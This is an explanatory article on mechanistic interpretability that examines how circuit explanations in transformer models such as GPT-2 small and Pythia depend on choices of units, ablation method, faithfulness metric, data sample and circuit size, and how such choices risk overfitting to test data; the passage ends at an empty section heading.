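# Choosing the size and detail of circuit explanations, and the risk of fitting them to the test data

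## What a circuit explanation claims and which choices it rests on

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs and what each part computes. One of its main products is the circuit, a small part of the network that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. To find one, a researcher chooses how to divide the network into units, how many units to keep, how to describe what they compute and which inputs the explanation covers. Early results usually guide these choices, and researchers often use the same results later as evidence for the finished explanation. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could prove false. To judge a circuit by that standard, readers first need to know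 exactly what researchers claim about it.

### The network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary".

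Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs it. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On a prompt with that average difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

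GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. These components are connected by the residual stream, a vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each component takes its input from that sum and adds its output to it. A head in layer 1 can therefore affect a head in layer 9 directly, without going through the layers between them.

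A computational graph records all these possible influences. Its nodes are the input, the heads, the MLP blocks and the output, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can use its output. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The count treats a head's query, key and value inputs as separate endpoints. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies. Each of these inputs, for a head in block *b* (counting from 0), has 1 + 13*b* possible sources, which are the model's input and the 13 components of each earlier block. This gives 31,320 edges into the heads, and another 1,014 run into the MLP blocks and 157 into the output. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the graph's edges and the nodes they join.

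### Ablation, patching and the faithfulness score

A subgraph cannot run by itself, because its components still need a value on every missing edge. Researchers therefore run the whole network and replace the values on edges outside the circuit, which is called ablation. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a run on one other input, which is usually called activation patching.

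Patching takes two runs. The researcher first runs the model on a counterfactual prompt, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave an apple to", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, replacing everything outside the circuit with the saved values. If the model still prefers "Mary", the edges inside the circuit carried enough information to do the task. Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest intact tests whether the model needs the circuit.

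The replacement value affects which mechanisms a circuit includes. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts from the same template with three unrelated names. Such an average preserves what those prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes what varies, such as which name it is, whereas zeros remove both. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude that the task and the ablation are inseparable. They advise using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and averages if the researcher takes that decision as given.

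Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, C the circuit, "full" the intact model and ∅ the empty circuit, that is, the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The scale has no hard ends: a circuit that favours the correct name more strongly than the model does scores above 1, and one that does worse than the empty circuit scores below 0.

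The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has an average logit difference of 3.10, against 3.56 for the full model. If the empty circuit has no preference between the names, then m(∅) = 0 and f = 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87, which agrees with the 87% they report. If the counterfactual prompts instead push the empty circuit towards "John" as strongly as the full model leans towards "Mary", then m(∅) = −3.56. With the circuit's logit difference still at 3.10, f = 6.66 / 7.12 = 0.94. The score is higher only because the baseline is lower, since the circuit's output is the same in both cases.

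### How researchers arrive at a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the workflow that earlier circuit papers shared. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicits it, a metric and the units to divide the model into. They then patch the connections between units one at a time and discard those that make little difference. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates this search. It works backwards from the output and deletes a connection if doing so moves the circuit's predictions away from the model's by less than a set threshold.

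Many current methods find circuits by ranking edges. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The method scores every edge on every prompt, either by patching it or by using a gradient-based approximation that takes less compute. It then averages the scores over the dataset and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more. The resulting circuit depends on the model, the prompts, the scoring rule and the cut-off. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) therefore treats a circuit as a statistical estimate that varies with the sample of inputs.

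A subgraph shows where a computation happens, but not what is computed. To explain that, the researcher needs a candidate function, which is a hypothesis about what the circuit computes. Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit identifies the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assigned each step to a group of heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect the repetition, S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the other name to the output.

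This stage has no fixed procedure. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that researchers guess a function, design an experiment to check the guess and revise it, repeating the cycle several times. They add that papers rarely show this process because only the final description is published.

### The five parts of a complete claim

A full circuit explanation has five parts. A researcher can change any of them after seeing results, and the right-hand column of the table gives a plausible change for each. Such a change is a post-hoc choice, meaning a choice about the claim or the analysis made after seeing results that bear on it.

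| Part | In the IOI explanation | A possible change after seeing results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | Attention heads at particular token positions | Separate each head's query, key and value inputs |
| Subgraph | 26 heads and their connections | Add heads that turn out to matter |
| Candidate function | Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other | Say that some heads pass on a position and not a name |
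| Input domain | Prompts from 15 templates with two names, one of them repeated | Drop a template on which the circuit does badly |
| Tolerated error | Similar average logit difference (measured gap: 13%) | Settle on a limit of 20% after measuring 18% |

The choice of units determines what the score measures. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads and left the MLP blocks running throughout their main experiments. The 87% score therefore measures 26 heads working with every MLP block in the model, and it can't show that the heads could do the task without those blocks.

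The researchers revised the subgraph in this case after an experiment. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They selected eight of these heads, named them Backup Name Mover Heads and added them to the circuit. This revision was sensible and openly reported, but the final circuit now depends partly on that experiment, so a proper test of it needs prompts that the experiment didn't use.

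Whether a circuit explanation is true can depend heavily on which inputs it claims to cover. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) compared several IOI circuits with GPT-2 small, separating the prompts the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but reproduced only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The claim "This circuit reproduces how GPT-2 small handles IOI prompts" is therefore false, though it is close to true if limited to prompts the model gets right. Someone who saw these numbers could narrow the claim in this way without saying so. The narrower claim might well be accurate, but the same numbers could hardly count as a fresh test of it.

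Calling a circuit "faithful" has no definite meaning without saying how error is measured and how much is tolerated. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test whether the circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often, meaning that the circuit's chance of doing better on a random prompt is within a tolerance ε of one half. The IOI circuit fails this test. The test differs from average faithfulness because it ignores the size of the errors. If the empty circuit scores 0, a circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt has a faithfulness of 0.997, but it never outscores the model and so fails for any reasonable ε. A circuit with large errors could pass if it scored too high on half the prompts and too low on the other half. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) instead has the evaluator name a minimum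 fidelity and certify the claim only when a confidence bound clears it.

### Leaving parts out and describing parts coarsely

An explanation can be simpler than the network because it leaves things out or because it groups them together. In mathematics, leaving things out gives a subset, which contains only some elements of a collection. Grouping them gives a quotient, which covers the whole collection but treats each group of equivalent elements as a single item. A street plan of one district is like a subset of a city map, and a plan of the whole city that shows only the districts is like a quotient.

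Choosing 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes a subset of the model. Sorting those 26 into seven classes, and saying only that one class copies names, takes a quotient, because the description no longer distinguishes the heads within that class. The behaviour being explained can be simplified in the same two ways. The indirect object identification (IOI) templates restrict the inputs to a subset, and predicting only which name gets the higher logit, not by how much, groups many different outputs together.

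The two simplifications need different tests because they fail in different ways. Omitting components is a mistake when they matter, and ablating everything outside the circuit can reveal this. A description is too coarse when it treats two things as the same but the network handles them differently. Ablating everything outside the circuit can't detect this, because the heads inside run on their real weights however the researcher describes them. A faithfulness of 0.87 is therefore evidence about the subgraph but hardly any evidence about the three-step algorithm.

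Testing a coarse description requires swapping things that it treats as equivalent. Wang and colleagues did this for the Duplicate Token Heads and the Induction Heads, another class in the circuit. They hypothesized that both classes signal the position of the first "John", not the name itself. They compared the effects of their patches with the drop in logit difference from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching in outputs from prompts with a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop, while outputs from prompts with an altered position signal caused at least 88%. This supports the description much better than any faithfulness score could.

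### Terms for data and for comparing circuits

A researcher looks for candidate explanations on one set of prompts, the discovery data. The researcher then uses selection data to choose among the candidates, and test data to judge the chosen one, once. The MIB benchmark provides a training split for finding circuits, a validation split for tuning the method, and two test sets. One test set is private, and users submit their circuits without seeing its prompts. For IOI, these prompts contain names and objects that are absent from the public data.

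A stratum is a subset of the inputs that a researcher analyses separately. In IOI, one natural division is by whether "Mary" comes before or after "John" in the opening clause. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, and the circuits clustered by prompt format.

A transfer test evaluates a circuit found on one set of inputs on a different set. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran this test across five sets of inputs, which gives a five-by-five table of scores.

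The Jaccard index compares two circuits directly by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. However, overlap is a poor guide to function. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), an automatically discovered IOI circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual circuit but had a faithfulness of zero.

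### Why the search needs freedom and the test suffers from it

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which allow 2^32,491 subsets, a number with nearly 9,800 digits, even without counting the functions that could be proposed for each. Nobody could write down the right circuit in advance, so researchers have to let results guide them. Otherwise they would miss things like the backup heads. Conmy and colleagues say that researchers repeat the workflow with a slightly different dataset or granularity "until they are satisfied with the explanation".

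The more freely a researcher can adjust a claim to fit a set of prompts, the less its fit to those prompts counts as evidence for it. If the researcher would have answered any bad result by changing the units, the subgraph or the domain, then no result on those prompts could have refuted the explanation. Trying many variants and reporting the best also tends to inflate its score through luck, which is selection bias. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that any discovered circuit may have overfitted to accidental cues in the dataset instead of capturing the concept under study. Sharkey and colleagues think the field has too often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. A reader who sees only a final faithfulness score of 0.87 cannot tell whether the researcher fixed the claim before looking at those prompts or revised it repeatedly to fit them.

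## Choosing the units of analysis and the method settings

The IOI circuit's faithfulness of 0.87 depends on the unit of ablation. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, so the heads they kept could still use connections that the described circuit leaves out. Miller and colleagues pointed out this mismatch and repeated the test on the same model and circuit, changing only the unit of ablation from heads to individual connections. When they ablated every connection outside it, the circuit recovered, on average, close to 150% of the full model's logit difference, so it favoured the correct name much more strongly than the model does.

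### Heads, edges, neurons and token positions

Most circuit studies use attention heads and MLP blocks as their units. Some use whole layers, and others use finer units, such as single neurons or features (patterns of activation that a second network has learned to detect).

The researcher must also decide what to ablate in the resulting graph. Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component that receives it, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one receiver. Ablating a path isolates one chain of components from input to output, which is the most specific test but rarely practical. In each block of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or not. That makes 26 options per block and 26^12, or nearly 10^17, paths through the 12 blocks.

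Finer units support more specific claims, but they also make it easier to fit chance patterns in the discovery data. GPT-2 small has about 200 times as many edges as heads and MLP blocks combined, so a search over edges can choose from far more possible circuits. Coarser units such as heads can each do several unrelated jobs, and a circuit made of heads doesn't show which of those jobs the behaviour depends on.

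Explanations also differ in whether they distinguish token positions. In the IOI explanation, a head belongs to the circuit only at particular positions, such as the second "John". Many automatic methods make one decision per edge and apply it at every position. If a model uses the same edge at the second word of some prompts and at the ninth word of others, a search that distinguishes positions would find two circuits, while a search that ignores them would find one.

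Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test: the level of detail of the graph, the type of component (node, edge or path), the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether the new values go into the circuit or into everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. For instance, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads with averages at specific positions, while Conmy and colleagues replaced edges between heads and MLP blocks with values from another prompt, at all positions. Equal scores from these two set-ups would therefore not mean that the circuits were equally good.

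The direction of patching determines where information can leak. The usual test puts counterfactual values on every edge outside the circuit, so the original information can flow only through the circuit. Another test runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and patches the original values into the circuit's components. In both tests, the circuit passes if the model gives its normal answer to the original prompt. But in the second test, the original information can leave those components along any edge, so a circuit that lacks necessary connections can still pass.

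The choice of replacement values can change a result just as much. An earlier study found a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, that identifies which sport an athlete plays, and tested it using averages as the replacement values. When Miller and colleagues used values from another prompt instead, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero. This would refute a claim that the circuit can do the task alone, but it doesn't refute the study's claim, which was only about where in the model the recall happens.

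### Scoring a circuit by its nodes or by its edges

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes two common ways of scoring a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps the selected edges and ablates all the others. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected outgoing edge.

A small invented graph with an input, two heads A and B, an output, and six edges shows the difference. A search has selected the three edges in the chain input → A → B → output. Head A produces 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and head B copies what it receives from A. The logit difference is three times the value the output receives from A, plus the value it receives from B. The direct edges from the input to B and from the input to the output carry nothing useful. The full model therefore has a logit difference of 3 + 1 = 4, and the empty circuit has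 0.

| Edge | Selected | Edge-level evaluation | Source-level evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| input → A | yes | kept | kept |
| input → B | no | ablated | kept |
| input → output | no | ablated | kept |
| A → B | yes | kept | kept |
| A → output | no | ablated | kept |
| B → output | yes | kept | kept |
| **Logit difference** | | 1 | 4 |
| **Faithfulness** | | 0.25 | 1 |

Source-level evaluation keeps the whole graph here because the input, A and B each have one selected outgoing edge. It therefore gives a perfect score to a circuit that lacks the most important connection, A → output. That score is correct for the claim that heads A and B are enough to do the task, but badly wrong for the claim that the chain is enough.

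In a real model, there can be far more extra edges. A head in the first block of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the query, key and value inputs of later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. If any one of them is selected, source-level evaluation keeps all 409.

### Different circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits* measured the size of this effect while testing the broader assumption that circuits with different edges carry out different computations. The researchers kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target word next.

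The researchers sorted words by their frequency in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and used four frequency bands matched for word length. A control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, one for each combination of five models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), five conditions and three independent samples of prompts. They set each model's pruning threshold on the control condition so that tuning could not favour any one band.

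The circuits work reasonably well. In the four larger models, each circuit keeps at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own condition. Ablating only the circuit reduces accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

The circuits also seem to specialise when compared by their edges. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlap slightly more than two from different bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words are bigger. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands reach 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands reach only 71.7% on the rarer ones. A researcher who relied on these results alone could easily have concluded that the models use separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

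To check whether the differences have a function, the researchers started with the edges that appear in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added the edges that appear in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four. If the edges found only for rare words have a function specific to rare words, for example, they should help mainly with those words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred.

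| Pythia model | Edges kept | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain that transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The lowest transfer comes from the smallest model, which is poor at the task (30–67% accuracy, depending on the band). Other results are consistent with the transfer test. In the four larger models, edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Only 1–2% of the edges specific to one condition turn up in all three samples, so most of them look like noise from the search. The researchers also swapped residual-stream activations between prompts, a test that doesn't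 depend on the circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

The study's reported inflation of up to 85 percentage points comes from the universal core. The core's accuracy ranges from 12% to 62% at edge level and from 51% to 99% at source level, and the gap grows from 22 points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. In the largest model, a core that solves about 12% of the prompts by itself would look nearly perfect at source level. Complete circuits in that model already reach about 88% accuracy at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most about 12 points. The danger is therefore greater for incomplete circuits, which are what a researcher has in the middle of a search.

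### Could the study have missed a real difference?

A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it would have detected specialisation where it existed. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue token that selects between them. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier word in the prompt and copy the word after it, while under the other it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP blocks.

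The researchers then ran the same procedure on these six models, and it detected the difference every time. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is a good control for large differences. But the models were tiny, and the researchers had built the task to separate the two rules, so the result is little evidence that the procedure would detect subtle specialisation in a pretrained model.

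The transfer test has 80% power only if circuits do better on their own band by at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It would miss a smaller advantage more than one time in five.

The researchers did find a small advantage. Under the standard patching method, edges specific to one condition helped that condition by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, a statistically significant difference in all five models. They attribute it to the patching method because it nearly disappears when they ablate with zeros. But the three largest models perform near chance with zeros, which leaves little room for a difference to show. When they ablated with averages, the advantage was not significant in any model, but in those three it was 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger than under the standard method. There may therefore still be a small, real specialisation.

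Another limitation is that ACDC made one decision per edge for all token positions. If two bands use the same edge at different positions, the circuits would appear to transfer better than they do. In a separate check, the bands differed slightly in the positions where they use their shared edges.

The researchers repeated the core analysis on subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"), using another 75 circuits. Between 94% and 99% of the gain from band-specific edges transferred, and only one of the five models showed a significant advantage for a circuit's own band (1.9 points). The larger circuits for rare words didn't reappear, so that pattern is probably specific to the copying task. The researchers did not repeat the comparison of source-level and edge-level scores, so the inflation figures come from only one task.

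### When coarser units give a clearer answer

Nodes and neurons are sometimes more informative units than edges. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) got clearer results from them in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They asked whether models use different machinery for formal tasks, such as grammar, and functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does. They studied ten main tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found a circuit in the usual way, by ranking edges, using a gradient-based method called EAP-IG and a faithfulness target of 85%.

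The circuits hardly overlapped at the edge level. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, which is poor evidence for a separate formal network. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but between the groups it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A clustering algorithm did group the formal tasks together based on these scores, but a typical circuit was nearly useless on any other task, including tasks from its own group.

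Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison with nodes and with neurons (single coordinates of a component's output). Overlap again showed no formal group at either level, but in transfer between tasks, all the formal tasks now clustered clearly apart from the functional ones. Working only with edges would have given weak evidence for a division, while working only with nodes would have given fairly strong evidence. They published all three analyses, so readers can see that the answer depends on the unit.

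Circuit size may explain part of the difference. The edge circuits contain between 0.71% and 3.00% of a model's edges on average, depending on the task, while the node circuits contain around 25% of its nodes. Keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges, as in source-level evaluation, and a larger circuit is more likely to include what a related task needs. But size alone should also help unrelated tasks, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

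Jaccard values for different units aren't comparable either. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction *p* of the units have an expected index of roughly *p*/(2 − *p*), which is 0.01 for circuits with 2% of the edges and 0.14 for circuits with 25% of the nodes. An index of 0.11 is therefore about eleven times the chance level for the edge circuits but slightly below it for the node circuits. Unequal sizes also limit the index. If one circuit has 0.71% of the edges and another has 3.00%, their index can't exceed 0.71/3.00 = 0.24, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

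### The circuit as an estimate from a sample

Two researchers who agree on the units can still find different circuits because they use different prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* traces this to the scores of individual edges. The researcher wants each edge's average effect over all prompts of a given kind, but can only apply the cut-off to the average over a sample of them.

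An edge's effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, its standard deviation is often close to half its mean even with exact patching, and often exceeds the mean with a gradient-based approximation. Small errors in the average can then change which edges pass the cut-off and enter the circuit. Suppose the standard deviation of an edge's effect equals its true mean and the cut-off is 5% below that mean. An average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so the edge will fall below the cut-off in about 31% of samples. A circuit with many such borderline edges will vary from sample to sample.

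The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate this variation from a single dataset. The researcher draws prompts at random from the dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some prompts appear several times, and in a large dataset about 37% don't appear at all. The study created 100 such datasets for each combination of model and task, searched for a circuit in each, and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. It covered GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta.

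The mean index was 0.561. The study also changed the data in two other ways. The mean was 0.790 when the researchers generated new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. These three averages do not all cover the same tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. The right-hand column below averages only the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests.

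| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index, as reported | Mean for the same five combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Compared like for like, the bootstrap circuits are even less stable. The paper suggests that changes in wording affect the general mechanism less than sampling noise affects the choice of edges. That can't fully explain the difference, because a newly generated dataset is also a new random sample and should have the same noise. The circuits also differed in quality. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, their outputs differed from the model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test and on 15% in the test with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the two tests probably differed in some other way. The 0.561 figure is good evidence that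 circuits can be unstable, but it shouldn't be used as a general estimate of how unstable they are.

The paper tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 89 edges. Of the eight combinations in the bootstrap test, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard, with every resample giving the same circuit.

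Requiring circuits to stay similar from one sample to the next makes sense for claims about particular edges. A connection said to carry the subject's number should not vanish when the prompts change slightly. But similarity would be a misleading test of whether a circuit works. In the word-frequency study, the smallest Pythia model had the most similar circuits across samples (0.795) and was the worst at the task. The largest model's circuits were the least similar (0.385), yet they did equally well on each other's test data.

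### Changing the settings of the search

The search method also has settings, including the formula for scoring edges, the way to combine scores across prompts and the replacement value. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* compared seven combinations of these settings in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, measuring each circuit's overlap with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlaps were 0.071 for IOI and 0.086 for Greater-Than, a task where the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year.

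These low values are less alarming than they look because the circuits are very small. The IOI circuits have between 3 and 12 edges, and 0.071 means that a circuit of nine edges shares one edge with a circuit of six (1/14). All seven circuits also disagree with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they explain little of its behavior, and the differences between them support few conclusions.

On the Greater-Than task, a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 share only three of their 35 distinct edges (0.086), yet they disagree with the model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. A researcher who tried only one of the two settings would have had no sign that the other circuit existed.

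The choice of algorithm can matter even more. *Many Circuits* also extracted circuits with EAP-IG and compared them with ACDC circuits that had the same number of edges. The Jaccard index between the two methods' circuits ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits solved only 2–15% of prompts, compared with 88–96% for the ACDC circuits. Yet EAP-IG has the best average results on the MIB benchmark, so a method's average results are a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular task.

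The strength of the counterfactual is also a setting. Some researchers produce counterfactual inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and the amount of noise affects which edges seem important. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level around 0.2. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends testing a range of noise levels.

When the same researchers varied many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of 330 circuits. The most common edge, from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 92% of the circuits. The results are therefore not arbitrary, since the settings mostly affect which of a few hundred plausible edges are included. But that choice of edges still leaves enough freedom to matter if a researcher tries several settings and reports the one that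 gives the neatest circuit.

### Instability and uniqueness

Unstable results don't prove that a model has no single circuit for a task. Suppose that two edges have true mean effects of 1.00 and 0.99 and the circuit has room for only one. The first edge is the correct choice, so a unique answer exists. But if each effect has a standard deviation of 1 and the two vary independently, the researcher needs about 80,000 prompts before the difference between them reaches two standard errors. With a few hundred prompts, the choice is close to random. More data would remove this kind of instability, and exact patching might too where the search has relied on an approximation.

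Non-identifiability is a different problem, in which several circuits meet the criteria equally well and even unlimited data could not distinguish between them. Bootstrap results can look the same in both cases. For GPT-2 small, the Jaccard values sometimes formed more than one cluster. This would happen if the search kept returning a few distinct circuits, but a handful of borderline edges could also cause it. Stable results don't prove that a circuit is unique either, because a search that always breaks ties the same way will return the same circuit even when others meet the criteria equally well.

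*Many Circuits* provides stronger evidence because it compares what the circuits do as well as which edges they contain. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recur in all three samples from a band, but a circuit from one sample performs about as well on another sample's test data as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Different sets of edges can therefore perform about equally well, at least by this measure.

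It is less clear whether the model contains several independent routes to the answer, or one route with many interchangeable edges that ACDC cuts differently each time. The ablation results favour the second. If a complete second route existed outside a circuit, the model should still solve some prompts after losing that circuit, but it solves almost none. The researchers consider the question open and say that settling it would require ablating several circuits in the same model.

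## Choosing how large the circuit should be

After a search has ranked a model's edges, the researcher has to decide how many to keep. Faithfulness isn't enough to decide this, because the whole model always has a faithfulness of exactly 1, but a circuit that contains every edge explains nothing. A small circuit is easier to study but usually reproduces the behaviour less well.

Small circuits are also easier to test. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, notes that a 13-edge circuit has 78 pairs of edges and 8,192 subsets, few enough to test all of them, while a 400-edge circuit has 2^400 subsets. But a small circuit can still be hard to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) calls size only a proxy for interpretability, and the researchers spent about a day of work on each of three small circuits to find out what the parts did.

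### Rules for deciding where to stop

One rule is ACDC's effect threshold, τ, which limits how much each deletion can increase the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's. Because τ does not limit the total increase, small losses can accumulate. In the word-frequency study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016, but the resulting circuits had divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, 150 to more than 1,000 times the threshold.

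A threshold therefore doesn't fix the circuit's size or faithfulness in advance, so researchers have to try several. The same study tried 11 thresholds, discarded any threshold if another gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the model, and chose one of the rest for each model. The next threshold up or down would have changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three. The choice hardly affected the study's main result, since the share of the gain that transferred between frequency bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

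A second rule keeps the *k* highest-ranked edges. Rai and colleagues compared circuits that each had 5% of the model's edges. This makes the comparison fair in size but doesn't ensure that the circuits work. They ranked GPT-2's edges on seven variants of IOI with edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based approximation. When each circuit was tested on the variant it was found on, faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.40.

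The highest-scoring edges may not connect the input to the output. The usual solution is to work backwards from the output, adding the highest-scoring edges that lead into components already in the circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced this greedy procedure with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of at most *k* edges with the highest total score. The total scores were much higher, but faithfulness improved only slightly. They conclude that the edge scores are probably inaccurate, so a better way of choosing among edges can't help much.

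The third rule is to choose the smallest circuit that reaches a target. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models represent gender, used a target of 80% and enlarged the circuit by 10,000 edges at a time. Each step is less than 1% of the edges in its models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the reported circuit may still have thousands more edges than the target requires.

The choice of target can change which of two models seems to have the simpler mechanism. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training makes a model robust to small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. The table gives the number of edges each model's circuit needed.

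| Faithfulness target | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needs about half as many edges as the other model at 70% faithfulness, but eight times as many at 95%. The paper treats subgraphs below 85% as too unfaithful to be circuits, which excludes the only target at which the standard model needed fewer edges. The more common limit of 80% would have led to the same conclusion, but a limit of 70% would not.

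### How much the chosen size can vary

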